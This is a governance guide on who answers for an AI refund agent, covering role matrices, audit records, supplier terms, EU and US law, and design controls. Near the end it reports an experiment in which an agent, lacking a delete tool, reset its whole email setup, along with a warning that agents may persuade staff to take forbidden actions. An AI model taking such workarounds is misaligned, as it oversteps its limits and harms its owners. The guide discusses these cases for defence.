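| Activity | Executive | Owner | Designers | Security | Approvers | Monitors | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
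| Setting the mandate | A | R | C | C | C | C | I |
| Building | – | C | R/A | C | C | C | – |
| Testing | – | I | R/A | R | C | C | I |
| Approving release | I | R/A | C | C | I | C | I |
| Approving single refunds | – | A | – | – | R | I | – |
| Watching | – | I | C | C | I | R/A | I |
| Stopping the agent | I | I | I | R | I | R/A | I |
| Reporting incidents | I | A | C | C | R | R | I |
| Changing the model | I | A | R | C | I | C | I |
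| Retiring the agent | I | A | R | R | C | I | I |

Where a column contains several people, one named person holds the A. The lead designer holds it for building and testing, and the monitor on duty holds it for watching and stopping.

The owner writes and signs the mandate, but the executive is accountable for it, because otherwise the owner would set the limits of her own authority. The executive also appoints the owner, and is therefore at fault if the agent doesn't have one.

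Approvers decide on the mid-sized refunds, but the owner is responsible for how the approvals work, because she controls how much time approvers have and what they see on the screen. An approver who ignores the procedure still has to explain why, but she shouldn't have to answer for a procedure that nobody could follow.

Incidents need similar care because the owner may be tempted to play them down. Monitors and approvers therefore send their reports to the executive and internal audit at the same time as to the owner. Internal audit receives information but has no other role in any row of the table, because if it advised on a release, it would later have to judge its own advice.

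### Why some roles stay apart

A designer who has worked on the agent for months knows what it should do and tends to test for that, so she may miss requests that no sensible customer would send. In the matrix, the designers run most of the tests and security runs the attacks, but the owner decides whether the results are good enough for release. Ideally, designers do not test the parts they built.

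*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) describes how software can enforce a similar separation. On GitHub, a platform where programmers store and review code, an agent called Copilot can propose a change but can't approve it or merge it into the main code. The person who asked Copilot for the change can't approve it either, because she would in effect be reviewing her own request. The shop could make the payment system refuse any approval from an employee who placed the order or asked the agent for the refund.

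Many such controls are optional, though. Farrag and Saber examined fifteen that force a check before work can proceed. For thirteen of them, the vendor's documentation describes a way to turn the control on or off or, in some cases, to bypass it. An organisation that relies on one of these controls should find out who can switch it off.

The owner's approval is an imperfect safeguard, because she may want the launch more than anyone else. Security has a C in that row, so it can only give advice. Wang and Liu (2026) point out in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* that a role matrix may not show whether one person can override another's refusal to accept a risk. They distinguish organisations with one final authority from those where several people must each accept the risk in their own area.

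Their example is an order system that starts to distinguish orders that customers cancel from orders that expire unpaid. Agents can quickly make this change throughout the code. But a payment may still arrive after an order has expired, so the change affects the people in charge of orders and those in charge of payments. You can't tell from the number of signatures whether both groups have the final say, because one boss may be able to overrule them.

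The shop therefore needs a note under its matrix. The note could allow security to block a release over a security weakness and let only the executive overrule the block, in writing. The executive then has final authority. If nobody may overrule security, two people have final authority over the release, and the row should have two As.

Stopping the agent is urgent, so it needs a different arrangement. The monitor or security can stop it at once, and the owner hears about it afterwards. If a monitor saw refunds going to the wrong people and spent half an hour looking for the owner, the agent would receive about 40 more requests. The owner may also hesitate, since a stop makes her results look bad.

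Goujon applies the same asymmetry to policy changes. Either of two people can tighten a rule immediately, because refusing an action creates no new security risk, but both must sign before anyone loosens one. Stopping the agent does make customers wait for their money, which is a reason to let the owner decide when it restarts, with the same care as for a release. The shop should also promise not to punish monitors for a stop that proves unnecessary. Otherwise, they will probably ring the owner anyway.

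### What a firm of five can combine

A much smaller organisation can't fill seven roles with seven people, but combining roles can be reasonable. In Goujon's cost model, even a company with 500 software components needs only two full-time posts to cover all five human roles. The posts cost €270,000 a year, or 60% of the annual cost of running and governing the agents, although these figures are assumed, not measured. Goujon still insists that nobody should both write and audit the same policy.

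With five people, the shop could divide the roles like this:

| Person | Roles |
|---|---|
| Director | Executive and owner |
| Developer | Designer |
| Office manager | Security and monitor |
| Customer service employee | Approver |
| Bookkeeper | Internal audit |

The director loses the check that a separate executive would provide, but in a firm this small she would make the final decision anyway. Security and monitoring fit together because both involve looking for problems in something another person built. If the office manager knows little about security, the shop can pay a specialist to attack the agent before release.

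The customer service employee can cover for the office manager as monitor. This is not ideal, because she would be watching the results of her own approvals, but it is better than having nobody watch. The developer should never approve a release in the director's place, so if the director is away, the release waits.

The bookkeeper's position is the weakest part of the arrangement, because she has to criticise the person who pays her. She also can't approve refunds, even on busy days, or she would be checking her own work. An outside accountant, who would have less to fear, could examine a sample of refunds once a year.

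### When the roles exist only on paper

An agent usually loses its owner unintentionally, when the owner changes jobs and the agent keeps running. Typical signs are alerts that go to a former employee's address, a review date that passed months ago and a monthly bill that no department recognises. IMDA recommends issuing all agents' identities from one central system, partly so that the organisation can remove those it no longer needs. The shop could check the owners recorded in that system against its staff list every month and suspend any agent whose owner has left. If an agent's identity belongs to a supervising agent, someone has to follow the chain of supervising agents until it reaches a person.

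An owner without power is harder to spot because the matrix looks complete. The business owner in Goujon's matrix is close to this position. He is accountable for accepting the remaining risk once a year, but other people mostly control that risk, since they only consult him about the agents' limits and only inform him when someone tightens a policy.

In the shop, such an owner might learn from a customer that the model had changed, or ask for another week of testing and find that the agent went live without it. A useful test is to ask when she last refused or delayed something and what happened next. If she never has, perhaps nothing went wrong, or perhaps everyone knows her refusal wouldn't count. To do the job, she needs time, a budget, and the authority to suspend the agent without asking permission.

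The opposite problem is that blame falls on someone near the end of the chain. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. Farrag and Saber summarise the idea as the nearest human operator absorbing responsibility for a failure despite having limited actual control. In the shop, that operator would be the approver, whose name is on the payment.

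The system's settings may limit a person's control, however skilled or attentive she is. Farrag and Saber give an example from GitHub's automatic merging. A person can approve a code change that merges later, once all the required checks pass. In the meantime, people or agents with permission to edit the code can alter the change without switching off the automatic merge. Optional settings can prevent this, but they appear to be off by default. The merged code may then include changes that the person who approved it never saw.

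A refund could go wrong in the same way if the agent changed the amount after an approver had accepted it. The payment system should therefore tie each approval to an exact amount, order and recipient, and cancel the approval if any of them changes.

A crumple zone also shows up in incident reports. If they keep ending with "approver error" and a recommendation for more training, while the agent, the screen and the workload stay the same, the organisation is probably blaming the wrong person. Each report should include what the approver could see, how long she had and whether she could realistically have said no.

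### Whether anyone can fairly be responsible

Even a good matrix may assign responsibility that no one can bear. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People are normally held responsible only for what they could predict and control. If nobody can predict what a machine will do, no human meets this condition, and the machine can't bear responsibility either.

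Philosophers disagree about how serious the gap is. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) cites Königs, who doubts that it is a real problem because existing institutions can absorb the uncertainty. It also cites Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who find four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Filling one may leave the others open.

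Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves claim to prove that, above a certain level of autonomy, no legitimate division of responsibility among individuals exists. They treat responsibility for an outcome as a whole that people and AI agents share, and they set four conditions:

- Attributability: nobody has a share unless their action affected the probability of the outcome.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share is larger than the probability that they could have given the outcome, knowing what they knew and what they were about to do.
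- Non-vacuity: at least one participant has more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 100%.

The proof also assumes that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its supervisor would do and what it decides for itself, that participants can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they can affect it, and that participants' behaviour settles into a single stable pattern when they react to one another. The theorem applies only if there is a feedback loop that includes at least one human and one AI agent.

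To measure autonomy, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two fractions: how often an agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest result among the agents in such loops, and *n* the number of participants in the smallest loop. The argument then has four steps:

1. Some outcomes arise only from the loop, so by attributability nobody outside it can have a share.
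2. Because part of each agent's reasoning is hidden from the others, nobody in the loop can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*.
3. By foreseeability, no share can be larger than 1 − *a*, so all the shares together come to at most *n*(1 − *a*).
4. If *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, this total is below 100%, which breaks completeness.

The Accountability Horizon is a limit on autonomy equal to 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of participants in the smallest loop. For one person and one agent, it is 0.5. In a hypothetical trading system whose smallest loop has three participants, it is about 0.667. If autonomy in that system is 0.621, the participants' shares of responsibility can add up to 114%. If it is 0.700, they can add up to only 90%, which leaves a tenth of the responsibility with nobody. In another hypothetical example, officials review what AI systems have drafted,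 and the systems don't react to the officials' decisions. Because this arrangement has no loop, the theorem doesn't apply to it, however autonomous the systems are.

The final algebra is sound, but the steps before it can be challenged. People can sometimes predict an outcome even when the agent's reasoning is hidden. If an outcome happens nine times out of ten, anyone who knows that can expect it with 90% confidence without understanding the agent.

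The foreseeability condition can also assign very little responsibility to people who knowingly take risks. Suppose the owner knows that the agent pays the wrong amount in one refund out of a hundred, and she releases it anyway. Under this condition, she could have at most 1% of the responsibility for any such mistake. Most people would give her far more, because she knew about the risk and chose to take it.

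Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions. But they calculated the missing responsibility with the same formula that produces the limit, so no exception could have appeared. They acknowledge that the tests check only the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real organisations.

The theorem may be too optimistic for a business in one respect, because it counts software as able to bear responsibility. The hospital example has an autonomy of 0.175, well below the limit, but the one physician in the loop can bear at most 82.5% of the responsibility, and the rest falls on two AI models. If only humans count, a responsibility gap appears at a much lower level of autonomy.

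An organisation can assign responsibility by role in advance, and Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a version of this approach. Naming one human overseer can make the shares of responsibility add up. But if that person had no effect on the outcome, they are an owner without power, and the assignment violates both attributability and foreseeability.

The shop's owner is in a better position. She wrote the mandate, approved the release and can withdraw the agent, all of which affects the mistakes it can make. She can foresee that some refunds will go wrong, though not which ones. The theorem leaves most of this out because it covers a period in which the loop and everyone's way of acting are already fixed.

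Naming her in advance therefore settles who must explain a bad refund, see that the customer gets the right amount and fix the cause. This drops the idea that people answer only for as much as they could foresee. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention that courts sometimes do this too, when they hold each of several defendants liable for all of a harm they caused together. A matrix can't settle whether the owner deserves blame, because she may have done everything right and still have to answer for the result.

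The shop can also reduce the problem by preventing the agent and the approver from reacting to each other. Suppose an approver rejects a $400 refund and the agent tries again with a smaller sum and a more persuasive explanation. Sending every rejected refund to an employee instead would remove that loop. Better explanations of the agent's plans also help. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that transparency can't solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy, but in their model a more predictable agent counts as less autonomous, so their argument doesn't rule out a benefit from explanations that make the agent more predictable.

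### Which records show who accepted what

After a serious mistake, the shop will need evidence of who accepted the risk and what they knew at the time. Software development is a good place to see how much of this evidence ordinary records provide, because programmers' tools log so much automatically. Farrag and Saber studied 121 archived documents about four coding agents (GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), including 18 policy documents from seven companies. They followed a code change through nine steps, from assigning the task to putting the code into use.

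| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Saved change by Copilot | The agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author | Whether that person read the change |
| Review in GitHub's audit log | That someone submitted a review | Whether the review approved the change, and what the reviewer checked |
| Merge into the main code | That the change went in | Whether anyone inspected it first |
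| Approval by Cursor's review product | That an approval took place | Whether a person or software made the judgement |

Most of the companies' terms make the user responsible for checking what the agent produces. Farrag and Saber found no record that would show the user had done so, for any of the four agents at any of the nine steps. An approval proves only that someone with the right permission approved the change, not that they understood it or knowingly accepted responsibility for it.

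Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions. Cursor also offers a product that rates the risk of a change and can approve it if the risk is below a level the user set beforehand. This may be legally consistent, since people can remain responsible for a task they delegate. But the record of the approval looks the same whether a person or the product made the decision.

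The name on a record can also fail to show whether a person or an agent did the work. Copilot's changes list the agent as author, but Claude Code posts replies to reviewers under the human user's account, and only a label in the text identifies them as the agent's. GitHub keeps its log of reviews for 180 days, which may be too short if a fault is discovered a year later.

Farrag and Saber read what companies publish but didn't observe how teams behave, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed. Claims that something is missing are also easy to get wrong, and later readers refuted five of their eight specific claims of this kind. Their broader finding about missing records survived further reading of the documents, but a single overlooked page could change it.

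The shop can improve on these records with little extra work. For each release, the owner could sign a short statement listing the version of the agent and its mandate, the test results she saw, the known weaknesses she accepts and any objection that the executive overruled. For each refund that needs approval, the system could add the approver's name, what was on her screen and the time of her decision to the records that the mandate already requires. IMDA suggests that organisations can require a written reason for high-risk approvals, and the shop might require one only for refunds close to $500. IMDA also advises organisations to record whether an agent acted independently or for a particular person, so the agent should never use an employee's account.

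An approver can still paste in the same written reason every time. But if the shop keeps a record of what was on her screen, an auditor can at least check whether the reason fits the evidence.

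## Dividing duties with suppliers, and what the law requires

The shop's owner can take responsibility for the refund agent, but she can't control all of it, because other companies supply the model, the computers it runs on and some of its tools. If a supplier causes a bad refund, the customer will still complain to the shop. So the owner needs to know what each supplier does, what it has promised in writing, and what the law requires of the shop regardless of those promises.

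### One wrong refund along the supply chain

Suppose the customer with the cracked $40 kettle also bought a $90 coffee machine last month. She writes only that "it arrived cracked", and the agent refunds the coffee machine. No employee checks the refund, because it is below $100.

IMDA's supply chain has six parties, and each of them could have prevented this.

| Party | Its part in the refund agent | What it could have done |
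|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model that reads the message | Made the model better at matching complaints to orders, or published how often it gets them wrong |
| Platform provider | Runs the model and the agent | Warned the shop before switching to a new version of the model |
| Tool provider | Supplies the order search | Returned product names as well as order numbers |
| System provider | Assembles the agent | Tested it on customers with two recent orders, or made it ask which product was broken |
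| Deployer | Puts the agent to use | Set the payment system to reject a refund if the photograph and the order show different products |
| User | Sends the request | Given the order number |

One organisation can have several of these roles. The shop's own designers assembled the refund agent, so the shop is both system provider and deployer. If the shop had bought a finished agent from a software company, that company would be the system provider.

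The customer could have prevented the mistake most easily, but it would be unfair to blame her for an ordinary message. Responsibility should therefore depend on what each party knew, what the fix would have cost and how many other mistakes it would have prevented, as well as on who could have prevented this one. A check in the shop's payment system is fairly cheap and catches the error whichever supplier caused it. Improving the model would take the developer far longer, but it would help every company that uses it.

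The separate logs don't settle who was at fault. The search tool's log shows that it returned two orders, as requested, and the payment log shows a valid instruction to pay $90, but neither shows why the agent chose the coffee machine. Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026) describes a similar gap in a hypothetical case where a chain of medical agents ends with the wrong drug and nobody has recorded what one agent passed to the next.

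Mistakes are even harder to trace when agents choose other agents. Srinivasan (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, considers an agent that hands a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's. No person chose that combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part. Product liability law's rules for component parts assume that the manufacturer chose the parts in advance. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require records of these interactions before courts have to improvise.

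### From three parties to six

In 2023, Shavit and colleagues made an early attempt to divide these duties among only three parties. The model developer trains the model and so broadly determines what it can do. The system deployer builds and runs the larger system, which includes writing the standing instructions, connecting the tools and providing the user interface. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal.

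The middle role, system deployer, is broad. In the paper's example, a software company builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI is the model developer because it trained the model. But it also runs the platform and connects the model to tools, so it and the software company are both system deployers. Shavit and colleagues leave open how two companies in the same role should divide its duties, which is often what a customer needs to know.

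IMDA's longer chain splits the middle role into platform providers, tool providers, system providers and the deployer. IMDA separated platform providers from system providers only in version 1.5. The terms don't match OpenAI's exactly. A company that builds and runs an agent for the shop would be a system deployer in OpenAI's version but a system provider in IMDA's, where the shop is the deployer. A contract that mentions "the deployer" should therefore define the term.

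Shavit and colleagues expect each party's share of responsibility, which neither list specifies, to depend on the setting. If a doctor uses an agent for diagnosis in a hospital, more responsibility may fall on the doctor. If a company sells the same agent to the public as an app, more should perhaps fall on the company, because its users can't judge a diagnosis. A shop's customers are more like the app's users, since they can't see the returns policy the agent applies or the other orders it looks at.

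The paper proposes that society agree on basic good practices for each party, so that after an accident people can see who didn't follow them. Nearly three years after the paper, the norms for reasonable AI safety were still emerging, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

### What suppliers' terms leave to the customer

Suppliers' standard terms already divide responsibility, mostly in the suppliers' favour. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. Two researchers independently coded the documents' terms on ownership, responsibility and liability, data, and use.

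Users usually own what the tool produces but have to make sure it is correct and legal. Providers differ more in how they handle losses and lawsuits.

| Provider | What its terms provide |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users must check the output. Some business customers get protection against legal claims about it, but lose this if they switched off or ignored safety features. |
| Anthropic | Use is at the user's own risk. The company's total liability is limited to $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is larger. |
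| GitHub Copilot | Users must ensure that the tool's suggestions break no law and infringe nobody's rights. |
| Cursor | Users must defend the company against claims that arise from unauthorised use, broken laws or material they submitted. |
| Replit | The company accepts no liability for accuracy, and users must compensate it for losses that their use causes. |

Under Anthropic's limit, someone who had paid $60 could recover no more than $100, however much damage the tool did.

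Treude argues that these terms treat whatever an agent does as an extension of what its user wanted. This is reasonable when a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it, but much less so when an agent makes a long series of changes that nobody reads. Some terms already cover that kind of work. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, make users responsible for all "Actions", which include operating other software on their behalf.

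The study is a limited guide to the terms the shop would sign. It covers published terms for coding tools, including some written for consumers, and large customers may negotiate better ones. Treude also doesn't examine whether courts would enforce the terms.

Terms written for businesses can be strict too. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that an unnamed major provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic provides test versions of products "as-is" and has no obligation to cover legal claims, so the shop should keep them away from payments.

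The supplier may even hold the shop responsible for what its customers do. Anthropic's new usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), an article by another law firm, warns that a company with a customer-facing chatbot could breach the policy through its users' behaviour. The policy also requires human oversight for high-impact decisions about people. The shop should put matching rules in its own terms of use, but they will help only if someone enforces them.

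An indemnity is a supplier's promise to reimburse the shop if someone sues it. It doesn't solve the problem, though executives often assume it does. Observer points out that an indemnity doesn't prevent the lawsuit and almost certainly limits how much the supplier will pay. It also doesn't bind regulators or the customer, who never signed it.

### What to ask for in a contract

An indemnity pays for some of the damage afterwards. The shop also needs terms that help it prevent mistakes and explain them. Five are especially useful:

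| Term | What the shop should ask for |
|---|---|
| Tool-call logs | A record of each tool the agent used, what it sent and what it got back, in a form the shop can download |
| Scoped credentials | A separate identity for each agent, and keys that open only the systems and actions it needs |
| Notice of model changes | Enough warning to repeat the shop's tests, and the right to keep the old version until they are finished |
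| Incident notice | A deadline, in hours, for reporting attacks and serious faults that could affect the shop |
| Data handling | What the supplier stores, where, for how long, and whether it uses the data to improve its products |

IMDA recommends asking the supplier for the logs, the credentials, an account of how it handles data, and terms on security and performance. With tool-call logs, the owner could see whether the order search had returned the product names when the agent refunded the coffee machine. If it had, the model probably caused the mistake. Otherwise, the shop should ask the tool provider to change the search.

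The shop needs notice of both model changes and incidents because the supplier often finds out first. A new version of a model may be better on average but worse at the shop's claims, and the shop won't know to retest its agent unless the supplier reports the change. Incident notice needs a deadline because the two sides may interpret "promptly" very differently. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has told "dozens of third parties" what its agents did to their systems. Those organisations had to rely on OpenAI to investigate and to decide to tell them, whereas a customer can at least write a deadline into the contract.

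The terms on data are worth reading carefully because they differ between suppliers. Treude found that OpenAI's general terms let the company use content to improve its services, while those of JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, distinguish the customer's data from anonymous usage statistics. For the shop, "content" would include its customers' addresses and photographs.

Many suppliers will refuse at least some of this, and a small shop can't rewrite a large company's contract. IMDA's advice in that case is to find another supplier, build the agent in-house or give it a smaller job, for example one without sensitive data. The shop can also make up for some missing terms itself:

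- If the supplier won't provide logs, the shop can record every request that reaches its own order database and payment system. It won't see the agent's reasoning, but it will know what the agent asked for.
- If the supplier won't announce model changes, the shop can submit the same fifty old claims every night and compare the results. A sudden difference suggests that something has changed.
- If the supplier offers only broad access keys, the shop can put its own software between the agent and the payment system and block everything the mandate doesn't allow.

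None of these can replace notice of incidents from the supplier, because the shop can't see an attack inside the supplier's systems. If the supplier also refuses to give notice, the owner has to decide whether the agent should handle customers' addresses at all.

In IMDA's case study, the pharmaceutical company MSD by default allows agents that come with bought software to work only within the vendor's own platform. The vendor has presumably tested its agent there, but probably not in every combination with other companies' systems, and the standards for connecting them are still immature. The shop could apply the same rule to an agent in its email software by letting it sort and summarise messages but keeping it out of the order database.

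MSD claims that this restriction preserves the productivity benefits of approved uses, though the case study contains no figures. The restriction has a drawback, because the most useful agents often work across several systems. The refund agent needs orders, payments and email, so it couldn't work inside one vendor's platform. For an agent like that, the shop has to test the connections between systems itself.

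### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. A company's role depends on what it does, whatever the contract calls it. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* notes that a deployer or someone who modifies a system can become its provider. A company that alters a bought agent should therefore check whether it has taken on the provider's duties.

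The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, describes two groups of these systems. The first is stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and the second is AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems. According to Glassman's summary, the people in charge must be able not only to monitor the system but also to override its output and to intervene or halt it safely, for example with a stop button.

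Article 26 covers deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, a deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions and have competent people oversee the system;
- monitor how it works and manage the data that goes into it;
- keep its logs for at least six months;
- tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents;
- tell workers' representatives and the affected workers if it uses the system at work;
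- tell people when AI assists a decision about them.

Employers must inform workers before starting to use the system, according to the text of the article on law firm Mishcon de Reya's website. Informing workers requires less than consulting them, and duties to consult come from other European and national laws, as *Recital 92* on artificialintelligenceact.eu makes clear.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blamed delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national bodies and procedures,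 which had made compliance harder than expected.

The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because kettle refunds fall outside the listed fields. An agent that sorted job applications for the same shop probably would be. The shop could still use Article 26 as a checklist for the refund agent, since most of the duties it lists make sense for any agent that handles money.

Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to tell them that they are dealing with AI. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the postponement doesn't cover this duty. The shop built its own agent, so it is the provider and should tell European customers that a machine is answering them. California has a similar rule, but Observer reports that it covers companion chatbots and exempts customer service.

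### A company answers for what its agent tells customers

The best-known case about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own answer. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline to what the chatbot had said, as Dickinson Wright recounts.

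A small-claims decision doesn't bind courts in Canada or elsewhere, but American law takes a similar approach. An influential summary of US agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so a company can't blame the program as it might blame an employee who acted for his own purposes. Almost every state also has a law that lets an "electronic agent" make a binding contract without human review.

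Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* adds the doctrine of apparent authority. If a business puts an agent in front of its customers, they may reasonably believe that the agent can speak for the business, regardless of its private instructions. Suppose the refund agent promises a customer $300 before an employee has approved the payment. The mandate prohibits this, but the customer has never seen it, and the shop may have to pay. It therefore makes sense to check the agent's messages for promises before they go out, as well as to limit its payments.

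Srinivasan explains that since 1 January 2026 a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending themselves by arguing that it acted alone. The law doesn't settle how several companies should divide the damages.

Covered businesses must also comply with California's rules on automated decision-making from 1 January 2027. Glassman considers the rules' definition of human involvement the most precise available. A reviewer must know how to interpret and use the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

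Glassman suggests using this definition as a job description for an agent's owner, but it fits the shop's approvers even better. An approver who sees only "Pay $300?" and two buttons can't analyse the photograph, the order or the returns policy, so she needs to be shown them. If her manager always reverses her refusals, she has no real authority to change the decision.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
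| 1 January 2026 | California bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously |
| 2 August 2026 | EU duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| 1 January 2027 | California's rules on automated decisions |
| 2 December 2027 | EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

### Whether too much falls on deployers

Critics argue that this arrangement is too hard on deployers and too easy on model developers. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for developers. A deployer can't inspect or repair a model, and standard terms often prevent the deployer from recovering its losses, so a shop sued by a customer may have nobody to sue in turn.

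Suing a developer directly is difficult too. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable (liable even if they were careful), at least while judges see AI as socially useful. An injured person would have to prove that the company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its product, which is hard to do without settled standards to judge the company against.

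Small losses add to the problem. If a flaw in a model causes $50 mistakes at thousands of shops, hardly any of the shops will find it worthwhile to sue. The developer may then pay for very little of the harm, even though only it can remove the flaw.

Some lawmakers want to change this. In October 2026, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the proposed AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers could face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

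Europe has gone further with a revised Product Liability Directive, which brings AI systems under strict liability from 9 December 2026. That date comes from agentliability-co.pages.dev, an unsigned website. The directive is for people who suffer injury, property damage or data loss, so it wouldn't help the shop recover an overpaid refund.

One reason to hold deployers responsible is that they choose to use an agent. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, argue that an organisation should have legal duties when it lets an agent act without prior human review. The organisation decides which systems the agent can reach, how much it may spend and when it has to stop. A model developer may not know that a particular shop using its model exists. If developers paid for every mistake, the shop would have less reason to set a daily spending limit.

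Blaming developers can also be unfair. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, describes a panel in Washington where experts warned that liability is harder to establish when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong, or when several parties have modified an openly available model. They also cautioned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, thinks the existing law on harm needs only targeted refinements, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

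The two sides disagree largely about how much control a deployer has. A useful comparison, from the think tank interface, is Britain's law on automated vehicles, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle is autonomous enough. The passenger has little control over how such a car drives. The shop has more control than a passenger because it can limit payments and require approvals, but it can do little more about how the model reads a message than a passenger can about how the car drives.

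That suggests dividing liability by type of failure. The shop should pay if it gave the agent too much authority, skipped the tests or ignored a warning. A supplier should pay if it hid a known weakness or changed the model without notice, because the shop couldn't have protected itself properly against either. Courts already allow some claims against suppliers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant's discrimination claims to proceed against the company that supplied the employers' screening software. The case hasn't yet established that Workday is liable.

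The Hawley–Murphy bill would likewise cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage, but it deals only with hacking. Even if Congress passed it, the shop would have to rely on its contracts, or prove negligence, to recover the $50 it overpaid for a cracked kettle.

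## What designers do before release: controls, tests and staged rollout

Few shops will sue a supplier over a $50 refund, so most of the protection has to come from the shop's own designers, before the agent starts serving customers. For each entry in the agent's mandate, they decide how to enforce it and test whether that works. Then they give the agent a small share of the real work.

### Instructions and access rules

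A language model needs other software to move money. To pay a customer, the refund agent's model writes a short request that names a tool (the payment connection) and gives details such as the order number and amount. Ordinary software reads the request and carries it out. Designers can therefore set limits with an instruction in the prompt (the text the model works from), which affects what the model is likely to request, and with an access rule, which controls what the software does with the request.

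Instructing an agent not to make a request makes that request less likely, though nobody can say by how much. An access rule, such as the payment system's $100 limit, blocks the request whatever the customer wrote. IMDA adds that people word their instructions differently, while an access rule is the same for everyone.

Access rules suit limits that software can check, such as those on sums, recipients or file types, when breaking them would do serious harm. An instruction is enough for tone, or for what to ask a customer whose photograph is blurred, because a lapse does little harm and no simple check could replace the model's judgement. Limits that are serious but hard to check, such as the rule about injuries, need a second model as well as an instruction.

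| Entry in the mandate | What enforces it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 alone | Access rule in the payment system | Request $101, then three refunds of $40 on one order |
| Pay only the original buyer | A payment tool with no field for an account number | Ask for the money on a new card |
| Read only this customer's orders | Access rule in the order database | Ask about a neighbour's parcel |
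| Never change its own permissions | No access to the system that sets them | Request more access from the agent's own account |
| Pass injuries to a person | Instruction, plus a second model that reads each message | Send old messages that describe a burn without using the word |
| Write clearly and politely | Instruction | Have employees read a sample |

The payment tool in the second row needs no rule if it always refunds the card that paid for the order, because a fraudster then can't get the model to enter a different card.

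Sometimes the best fix is to change the data. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires for a financial institution in Hong Kong. During development, the agent kept relying on expired documents. According to IMDA, Cyber Sierra recorded each document's version and expiry date so that software would filter out expired ones, which is more dependable than telling a model to check dates. The shop could do the same with its old returns policies.

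Shavit and colleagues warn that an agent may get around an access rule by persuading someone else to take the forbidden action. The refund agent can't pay $400 itself, but it could email an employee to say that a $400 refund is urgent. The designers can make this harder by letting it request approvals only through a fixed form that shows the evidence.

An agent may also look for another route when it can't do what someone asks. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes a two-week experiment in which twenty researchers tried to trick agents that had email accounts, memory and almost free use of their own virtual computers. One researcher pressed an agent that belonged to someone else to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it eventually reset its whole email setup with her approval, and the owner had to reinstall it. Leaving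 out the delete tool gave no protection because the agent could still run almost any command on its machine. When the shop's software refuses a request, it should therefore return a next step, such as "send this to an employee", and the agent shouldn't have general-purpose tools to fall back on.

### Permissions and identity

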